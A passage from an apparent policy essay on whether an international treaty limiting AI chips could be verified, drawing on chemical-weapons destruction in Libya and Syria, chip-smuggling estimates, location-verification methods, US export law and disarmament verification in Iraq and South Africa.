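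The American programme cost about $40 billion, or over $1.3 million per tonne, which was more than twenty times the army's 1985 estimate. Russia spent much less, perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and the United States contributed about $1 billion towards one of the Russian plants. Each state had to pay for the destruction and its verification, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

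Destroying chips shouldn't cause delays or costs on this scale. By the estimate in the previous section, 20 million chips and their boards would weigh roughly as much as Russia's chemical stockpile. Shredding them under inspection would cost less than $10,000 per tonne, because it wouldn't require a plant built to contain nerve gas.

A delay would matter much more with chips, though. The United States wasn't planning to use the mustard gas that it was slow to destroy, and Russia could see that the remaining stock was under inspection. A company that was late in destroying its AI chips could keep running them in the meantime. An overrun of eleven years would be longer than the useful life of most of the hardware, so the treaty might achieve no more than waiting would have. States would therefore have to disable chips that were awaiting destruction.

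### Libya's second stock

Libya renounced its chemical weapons in December 2003 and joined the Convention early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, along with about 1,400 tonnes of ingredients for weapons and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks, while inspectors watched. Libya began destroying the mustard in 2010 and stopped in early 2011, when equipment failed and civil war broke out.

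After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported a stock of chemical weapons that he had never declared. OPCW inspectors examined it in January 2012 and confirmed that it included mustard agent and artillery shells made for chemical use. There were hundreds of hidden weapons, which probably held between one and two tonnes of agent, roughly 5% of the declared amount. They were also more useful in war than the declared stock, because the declared mustard agent was in bulk containers and the declared bombs were empty.

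Inspectors had worked in Libya for seven years without finding the second stock. Their job was to verify the government's declaration, and because the government appeared to be cooperating, other states had little reason to press for a wider search. The stock came to light because the government changed, and the shells might still be in their store if Gaddafi had stayed in power.

### What Syria left out

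Syria had stronger reasons to conceal weapons, and inspectors suspected almost from the start that it was doing so. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to attack, and Syria joined the Convention three weeks later under a US-Russian plan. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had taken the last of them abroad for destruction.

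The work on declared items succeeded. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals that left the country and all 27 production plants Syria had declared, according to its May 2026 report to its governing council, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*. But the same report concluded that, after more than twelve years, Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Syria had amended it at least seventeen times, and inspectors had settled only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014.

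Inspectors were suspicious largely because they found traces of nerve agents in samples from sites where Syria had declared no such work. Then, in April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, almost three years after Syria had supposedly given up its last chemicals. This evidence made it clear that Syria's declaration was probably false, but inspectors still didn't know where the remaining weapons were.

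Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June 2026. According to the OPCW's May report, Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. Its teams had reached over 20 sites and judged that at least four might belong in the declaration. Deteriorating barrels that had been underground contained two chemical warfare agents. The investigation stopped for some weeks in March and April 2026 because the region had become too dangerous.

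In May 2026 a team found dozens of rockets and aerial bombs, and thousands of pages of records, at undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that there were more than 70 munitions, and that the teams also found sarin ingredients and a stabiliser called hexamine, which investigators had already cited as evidence linking government forces to the attack on Ghouta. UN Geneva reports that some of the rockets were the same type as those used in that attack.

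Syria later declared another production plant, two storage sites and a chemical for making nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August it destroyed 42 empty aerial bombs in front of OPCW inspectors. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November another team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's declaration may therefore keep growing for some time.

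Governments disagree about how much of this was deliberate. Britain told the UN Security Council that the finds were further proof of an attempt to deceive, while Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's May report doesn't use the word, but it's hard to believe a government could have forgotten rockets of the type that struck Ghouta three weeks before it joined the treaty.

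Verification in Syria failed by Paul Nitze's standard of timely detection. Sarin killed people in 2017, but inspectors didn't reach the munitions until 2026. Knowing that Syria's declaration was incomplete didn't help much without a way to force it to disclose the rest. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the OPCW restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Assad's government never completed the measures the OPCW had demanded.

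Even a cooperative government can lose track of what it finds. Seventy-five previously undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Chips would be far more attractive to thieves, so a newly discovered cache would need a guard and an inventory immediately.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

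To find hidden weapons, any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory under Article IX, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member states vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, in Libya, Syria or anywhere else.

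Political risks probably explain governments' reluctance to request inspections better than the voting rule does, since that rule strongly favours the accuser. To make a request, a government must publicly accuse another of breaking the treaty and name a place. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state appears innocent, even though it may have moved the weapons the day before. Naming the right building may also reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities. And a country that demands access to a rival's military bases can expect a similar demand in return.

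Governments have also had quieter options, such as asking another member for clarification or asking the OPCW for technical help, as Britain did after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018. The United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of violating the treaty without requesting an inspection of either. In Syria, a special decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other members named, so a challenge inspection would have added little. Governments either lacked good information about where to look or didn't share it, and the war made many places too dangerous to visit.

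The longer nobody uses the right to request an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. A chip treaty could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that require no accusation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had such a quota, initially 20 a year, and both sides used it routinely. But those visits went only to sites on an agreed list, and states would probably resist a quota that covered every building in the country.

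The Convention's timings would also give a state too much time to move its chips. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. It can take another 12 hours to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and it can keep the inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land. A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 16 tonnes, so one large lorry could remove the invented state's entire cache on the first day.

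### How far chips resemble chemical weapons

The world had about 8.7 million chemical munitions and containers to destroy, a number similar to the tens of millions of H100-equivalents. But verification can tolerate less error with chips. Libya probably hid about 5% of its mustard agent. If a state with ten million H100s hid the same share, it would keep 500,000, which could in principle exceed MIRI's training limit in about an hour and a half.

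The danger of chemical weapons made them slow and expensive to destroy, but also harder to hide. Storing them safely takes guards, protective clothing and trained staff, and sarin can spoil within months or years unless its makers purify or stabilise it. A crate of chips is harmless and needs only a dry room. Hidden chips do become outdated, though, and using them requires electricity and cooling.

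Chemicals also leave evidence where people make or store them. Samples from Syrian sites revealed gaps in Syria's declaration, and barrels that had been underground for years still contained detectable agent. If chips had been removed from a site before an inspector arrived, the inspector might find heavy cables, cooling pipes and empty racks, but a lawful data centre would have these too. Chips are easier to trace through sales records than chemical weapons are, because a few companies make nearly all chips, whereas Syria could produce chemical weapons in its own plants.

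Ownership is another difference. Armies held nearly all the chemical stockpiles, so a government could order its own officers to open the bunkers. Private companies own most AI chips, and would want to protect their customers' data and their own designs. The Convention offers some encouragement, because the OPCW also inspects commercial chemical plants, roughly 240 a year before the pandemic. Those companies accept inspectors who check that they aren't making weapons, but they aren't asked to give up their most valuable equipment to be destroyed.

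Chemical weapons had almost no lawful buyers, and the United States paid more than $1.3 million a tonne to destroy them. A tonne of H100s with their boards, about 500 chips, would have cost over $15 million at the 2025 price. Theft was therefore a much smaller worry at a plant destroying chemical weapons than it would be at one shredding chips.

Most of the states that destroyed chemical weapons wanted to do it. Congress ordered the US army to destroy its ageing stockpile in 1985, well before the treaty. The weapons were dangerous to store, and nuclear and precise conventional weapons had made them less useful. Russia also had little military need for most of its stockpile, although the Arms Control Association notes that many countries have since accused it of keeping a secret one. Libya gave up its weapons to escape sanctions and isolation, and Syria did so to avoid an American attack.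 Libya and Syria are the two treaty members whose governments are known to have secretly kept some of their weapons. AI chips are profitable and still growing in military importance, so a state that destroyed them would probably be acting under pressure or because it feared what its rivals might build. Its motives would be closer to Libya's or Syria's than to those of the United States.

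## Can the number of existing AI chips be established?

Most countries buy their AI chips from a few foreign suppliers, which know how many they shipped. Inspectors could therefore compare a state's declaration with records that the state doesn't control. This wasn't possible in Syria, which made its own nerve agents, so nobody outside its government had a reliable record of how many weapons to look for. The comparison is probably the best test inspectors would have of whether a declaration is complete, but it needs records far more accurate than today's public estimates.

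### The balance

Nuclear inspectors check declared stocks with a material balance, an account that compares what came in with what is still there. For one country's AI chips, it would be:

expected stock = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

gap = expected stock − chips found

The hypothetical state from earlier declared 9,000 chips and hid 1,000 in a warehouse. Suppose its suppliers' records show that 10,600 chips entered the country, 200 left again, and 400 broke down and were shredded. Inspectors should then find 10,000. They count 9,000, so the balance shows that 1,000 are missing, even though no inspector has been near the warehouse.

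A gap can appear even if nobody cheated. Nuclear plants routinely report small amounts of "material unaccounted for", partly because nobody can measure every trace of plutonium left in the pipes. With chips, the cause might be a late delivery, a theft or an export recorded twice. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a gap ordinary errors could produce. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, a gap must reach about 3.3σ before they have a 95% chance of noticing it. To have the same chance of noticing that 1% of 22 million chips is missing, they need σ to be below about 67,000 chips, or 0.3% of the total.

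Outside estimates are much rougher than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its figures on who owns Nvidia's chips. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's share from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error, made by careful analysts, was about fifteen times the σ that inspectors could tolerate.

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects. If inspectors had the makers' ledgers, they could match serial numbers instead of comparing two totals, and ask the owner about each missing chip. They would also need a separate balance for each chip model, because a combined total in H100-equivalents would let a state hide one new chip by presenting two or three old ones.

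### What the records can establish

The best records come from the start of the supply chain. TSMC knows how many logic dies it made, although outsiders can only estimate the number from wafer counts because fabs keep their yields secret. The memory makers know how much HBM they shipped, and the packaging plants know how many finished units they assembled. Since each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks, these figures should be consistent. Hiding a large batch of chips would require several companies in different countries to falsify their records in the same way.

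Analysts already use a crude version of this check. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario AI 2027, estimated chip production from bottlenecks in the supply chain. It put the world's stock at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected growth of 2.25-fold a year. This implies about 18 million by the end of 2025, which is 10% to 20% below Epoch AI's estimates. That is good agreement for two methods that rely on outside information, but a gap of several million H100-equivalents is too large for these methods to reveal a hidden cache.

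Huawei's separate supply chain is harder to check. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used a very aggressive assumption of 800,000 chips for Huawei's 2025 output, double the highest public estimate. The Chinese government could also order Huawei and its suppliers to falsify their records together, so inspectors would have less reason to trust the figures even if they matched.

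Sales records are less useful because they usually name only the first buyer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Even total sales can be hard to establish. A US rule caps shipments of certain chips to China at 50% of the number of each that US customers have bought. To calculate the cap for Nvidia's H200, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had to estimate that Nvidia had sold two million of them and assume that 85% went to US customers. This gave a cap of 850,000 chips. If the true share were 75%, the cap would be 750,000.

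Customs records can show where chips went next, unless the contents of a shipment were falsely declared. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys. But the paperwork they leave can still be useful. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

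Inspectors would need access to data centres to count the chips in them, since public information misses most sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 systems and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of those in existence. Ownership can also be unclear. When an AI company rents chips from a cloud provider, Epoch AI assigns them to the provider, and some data centres belong partly to outside investors. Under a treaty, two companies might both declare the same chips, or neither might, each expecting the other to do it. Inspectors could avoid this by making the data centre's operator responsible for the declaration.

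Scrapped chips are a weak point in the balance because few owners had any reason to document them. MIRI's rule that broken chips stay on the register until an inspector sees them shredded would help only after the treaty began. Suppose a state had 10 million chips, and 3% of them failed and were scrapped before the treaty. If the state claims that 5% were, it can hide 200,000 chips, and inspectors have no debris to check the claim against.

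Following every chip from the factory would avoid many of these problems. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it would be much harder with millions of chips. It also would not account for chips that have already left the factory.

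### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling is the best test so far of how well outsiders can track chips. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, and it still doesn't know how many got in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates, one from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from the market for them inside China.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered schemes. It estimated that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips had been detected, with a median of 25%, although a note in the study gives the top of the range as 60%. The result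 depends heavily on this guess. Before any other adjustment, the same allegations would imply 2.8 million H100-equivalents if 10% of diverted chips had been detected, and only about 350,000 if 80% had been.

No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI partly relied on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumed a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit goods because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier deals. This seems reasonable, but it also means an entire network can go undetected until someone in it makes a mistake.

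The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. In a rough version of the calculation, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total number smuggled would be around 145,000. Its full model allows for much bigger sellers in mid-2025, when the United States had also restricted Nvidia's H20.

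The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the resale method about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled. These estimates exclude chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

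The interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which narrows the interval most when their errors are independent. But both rely on the same kind of news reporting, and several cases appear in both. If journalists have missed a whole type of smuggling, such as purchases by intelligence services, both estimates will be too low.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, which involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, prosecutors say the defendants used dummy servers to fool auditors. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in this case, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment describes $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a front company, but specifically says that only $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes in its model that the figure was between half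 of the $2.5 billion and all of it.

According to the indictment, the front company had far too little capacity to store or use what it was buying. An inspector might have detected the scheme by comparing the company's purchases with its floor space and electricity supply, without opening any servers.

The other case is a small-scale material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. This leaves some 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, but the figures don't show where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Kondi also investigated who owned an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips, apparently Megaspeed.

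Smuggled chips don't distort the world total, because Nvidia sold them and they appear in its figures, but they do distort the totals for individual countries. Inspectors who relied on legal sales would overestimate the number of chips in Malaysia and miss perhaps a third of the compute in China. The Chinese government might not know where these chips are either, since selling them isn't a crime there and sellers don't have to report to anyone. A treaty should therefore let states declare smuggled chips without penalty. American prosecutors might dislike this, but penalties would give every Chinese owner a reason to hide their chips.

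### Do other estimates agree?

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It modelled smuggling through shell companies, which re-export small orders from resellers, and through real cloud companies, which buy large orders and pass on a portion. It also found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock totalled about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered this figure unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the results as Epoch AI reports them, in H100-equivalents with 90% intervals in brackets.

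| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. Counted as individual chips, its total for the two years is 466,000, against ChinaTalk's 378,000. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its resale estimate, so all three could be wrong in the same direction despite their agreement.

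### What a missing 1% could do

If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million, slightly more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated from sales. Even an exceptionally thorough inventory that found 99% of this stock would leave 220,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If half of this is useful in training, the missing chips could together perform 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second:

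10²⁶ ÷ (2.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 455,000 seconds, or about five days

The same run would take about 13 days at the slower 16-bit training rate used earlier. At either rate, the chips could exceed MIRI's much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations within hours.

The stock has grown a lot since then. If it is approaching 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, a missing 1% would be nearly 500,000, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. Inspectors therefore need greater accuracy every year. The roughly 100,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month were about 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, but would be about 0.2% of 50 million.

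These figures assume that one cheater holds all the missing chips and can run them together. In practice, many would be broken, lost in storage or spread among small companies unaware of the treaty. A single cluster of 220,000 H100s would also draw about 300 megawatts, which might reveal it. But inspectors can't tell from a gap in the accounts alone whether it represents a secret data centre or thousands of clerical errors.

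### Plan A's figure of 98.5%

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on tracking chips well. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the aim is for both America and China to know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, reports that the plan would track 98.5% of chips, using audited sites called "whitesites". The summary does not explain how the figure was derived, but one can work out what would have to be true for it to hold.

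The 98.5% figure looks too optimistic for the stock of chips that existed at the end of 2025. If the agreement had begun then, the untracked 1.5% would have been 330,000 H100-equivalents, half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. To reach 98.5%, inspectors would have had to find the other half and account for every other chip in the world. If smugglers had moved 1.6 million, inspectors would have had to find about four-fifths of them.

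Accounting for 98.5% of the stock becomes much more plausible later, because the stock grows. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments make their deal in 2029, and it assumes a world stock of roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. The chips smuggled by 2025 would be about 0.3% of this, and many would have worn out. Inspectors could find none of them and still reach 98.5%, provided that nearly every newer chip had been registered when it left the factory. Reaching 98.5% therefore depends heavily on how early registration starts.

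Tracking 98.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents would still leave three million untracked, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine hours. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A can tolerate such a project better than most agreements could, because it lets lawful projects keep far more computing power, so the covert one would probably fall behind. Under MIRI's limits, no large lawful projects would exist to stay ahead of it, so tracking 98.5% of chips would be far from sufficient.

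Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have also estimated how accurately companies could account for their use of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each AI company log every job it runs, in hours of chip time, and have auditors check the log. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak for an enforced slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, that equals 60,000 chips running without explanation. A register of chips can't reveal this kind of cheating, because all the chips are where they should be.

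### Checking where chips are

Counting would be easier if chips could report their own location. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed five ways to check a chip's location: in-person visits, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and timing its replies to signals. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and the timing method met all four conditions.

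The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres by cable. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in mainland China. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone extracts the key and installs it in another device.

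CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and in every one the timing method detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. But Feldgoise said that timing has serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicion. IAPS recommends a similar combination, in which an odd timing result leads to a video inspection or a visit.

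The timing method would be less useful for a treaty than for export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but inspectors checking a declaration often need to tell one building from another. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same city without noticeably changing the timing.

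Chips that are switched off are a bigger problem. IAPS notes that the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, and the hidden caches that most worry inspectors may be in storage. A chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in transit or in a data centre with no outside connection. Inspectors could treat any such chip as unaccounted for until its owner produced either the chip or a certificate of its destruction. IAPS's earlier report *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested pairing timing checks with a central registry of chips, which would make this follow-up possible.

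Companies disagree in public about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed American tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the rules, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. On 30 November 2026, Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia would require location checks from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, though it gave no start date. Nvidia's tracking tool covered 100,000 chips, a tiny fraction of the number in use.

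### What American law requires

As of 5 December 2026, American law does not require chips to have any such feature. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls through tips, trade data and visits to foreign buyers. The technology researcher Tao Burga told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after they are first exported. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments. Trackers can expose a smuggling route, but hiding one in every crate would be unlikely to stay secret.

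On 16 November 2026, BIS announced that exporters would need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. Data centres and chip exporters must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers. Better paperwork would help build a baseline count of chips, but it may not be reliable, since the front company in the Supermicro case also had paperwork.

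Congress is considering a stronger measure, the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of becoming law (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose from a list that includes timing checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment in or out beforehand. The hair dryer and replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest that Rehman is right.

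The act may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill, together with two other bills on chip exports. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures on 3 December. His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress still has to pass the bill. China denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would probably not accept a treaty in which an American company ran the tracking servers, so each side would need its own servers or a set that both could check.

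Even if it passes, the act would supply only part of a baseline. The text that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A chip already running abroad would seem to be exempt unless its owner moved or sold it. Chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would not need a security mechanism. To count those chips, inspectors would have to get the ledgers of Nvidia, Google and the other American designers and check them against the chips in the cloud companies' buildings.

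## What happened when states could not prove what they had destroyed?

Inspectors can learn from a chip maker's ledger how many chips entered a country, but not what happened to any that are missing. If the owners scrapped them before any inspector arrived, the state has to show that the chips no longer exist. Iraq and South Africa both faced this problem after secretly destroying weapons in the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, accepted South Africa's account after about two years. Inspectors were still questioning Iraq's account twelve years later, when the United States invaded.

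### Iraq's missing weapons

In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, UNSCOM, was to supervise their destruction. According to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, Iraq kept some weapons back for about two months. Then, by Iraq's account, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal ordered officials to destroy them without inspectors present. That summer they disposed of filled bombs and warheads, bulk chemical and biological agents, missiles and launchers. Iraq said it wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

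The secret destruction prolonged the process by more than a decade. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork, so UNSCOM struggled to work out how much agent or missile fuel was gone, and when it had gone. Iraq had also lied about its biological weapons program. It disguised its main plant as a civilian one and did not admit that it had produced biological agents on a large scale until July 1995, when UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence. Kamal defected the next month, and Iraq handed over boxes of records that he had stored on his chicken farm. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt any Iraqi statement they couldn't check against other evidence.

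Inspectors had the most success with Iraq's missiles, because a foreign supplier had sold them. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had delivered, using the supplier's figures, Iraqi records and wreckage. Kelley (2023), who twice directed the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nuclear inspectors used a similar method, searching for the exact serial numbers of machines that they knew foreign companies had delivered.

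Iraq had made its own chemical and biological weapons, which were much harder to account for. In early 2003, Iraqi teams dug up a disposal site that had been too dangerous to investigate fully and found eight complete bombs, along with fragments. At best, the remains could show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, but not how many it had made. Liquids were even harder to account for. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and dumped it, but soil samples taken twelve years later could not reliably show how much it had dumped. In March 2003, Iraq was still preparing to propose a way to measure the anthrax and nerve agent it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003).

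People who had taken part in the destruction could have filled some of the gaps. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that month that Iraq had provided many of their names, according to the UN's transcript. But only people whom Iraq had nominated would speak without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness, UN News reports. Inspectors have less reason to trust the testimony of an official who fears his own government, even if it is true.

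By then UNMOVIC had a database of about a million entries and had grouped roughly 100 open questions into 29 clusters. For each cluster it suggested what Iraq could do to resolve it, partly to protect Iraq from ever-growing demands. Blix said that Iraq needed to produce the missing items, if they existed, or credible accounts of them, which left Iraq no way to satisfy him if it had neither.

Blix told the Council on 5 June 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of resumed programmes or of significant quantities of banned items. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent too, but couldn't document this even with the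 government gone and its officials in custody, because Iraq had destroyed the evidence needed to settle the question.

### How the IAEA checked South Africa

South Africa completed six nuclear weapons and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantlement in February 1990. By September 1991, workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium inside them and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Stumpf, who chaired the committee in charge, reports that a retired academic independently audited the process (Stumpf 1995). South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its uranium that October, but it kept the weapons programme secret until de Klerk announced it in March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents.

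Inspectors had to find out whether the declared uranium was all that South Africa had ever enriched. They first tried a material balance. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. It concentrates this isotope in its product and leaves behind depleted uranium, known as tails. Therefore:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

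This method failed because the plant's managers considered the tails almost worthless and had measured them badly. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the figures. The plant had left 370,643 kilograms of tails, and the average share of uranium-235 in them was 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. The uncertainty in the product, at two standard deviations, was therefore:

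2 × 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 526 kilograms of uranium-235

Cochran estimated that South Africa's entire production would have been enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs. At the same amount per bomb, 526 kilograms would be enough for about nine. The actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that amount, but it could still have supplied nearly two bombs, and it suggested that South Africa had declared too little.

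The IAEA therefore estimated how much the plant could have produced. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the evidence, which included registers of feed and product, records of which parts of the plant were running, and electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, an IAEA analyst recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations, including uranium losses. The analyst estimated the plant's output before learning South Africa's declared figure, so that figure couldn't influence the estimate.

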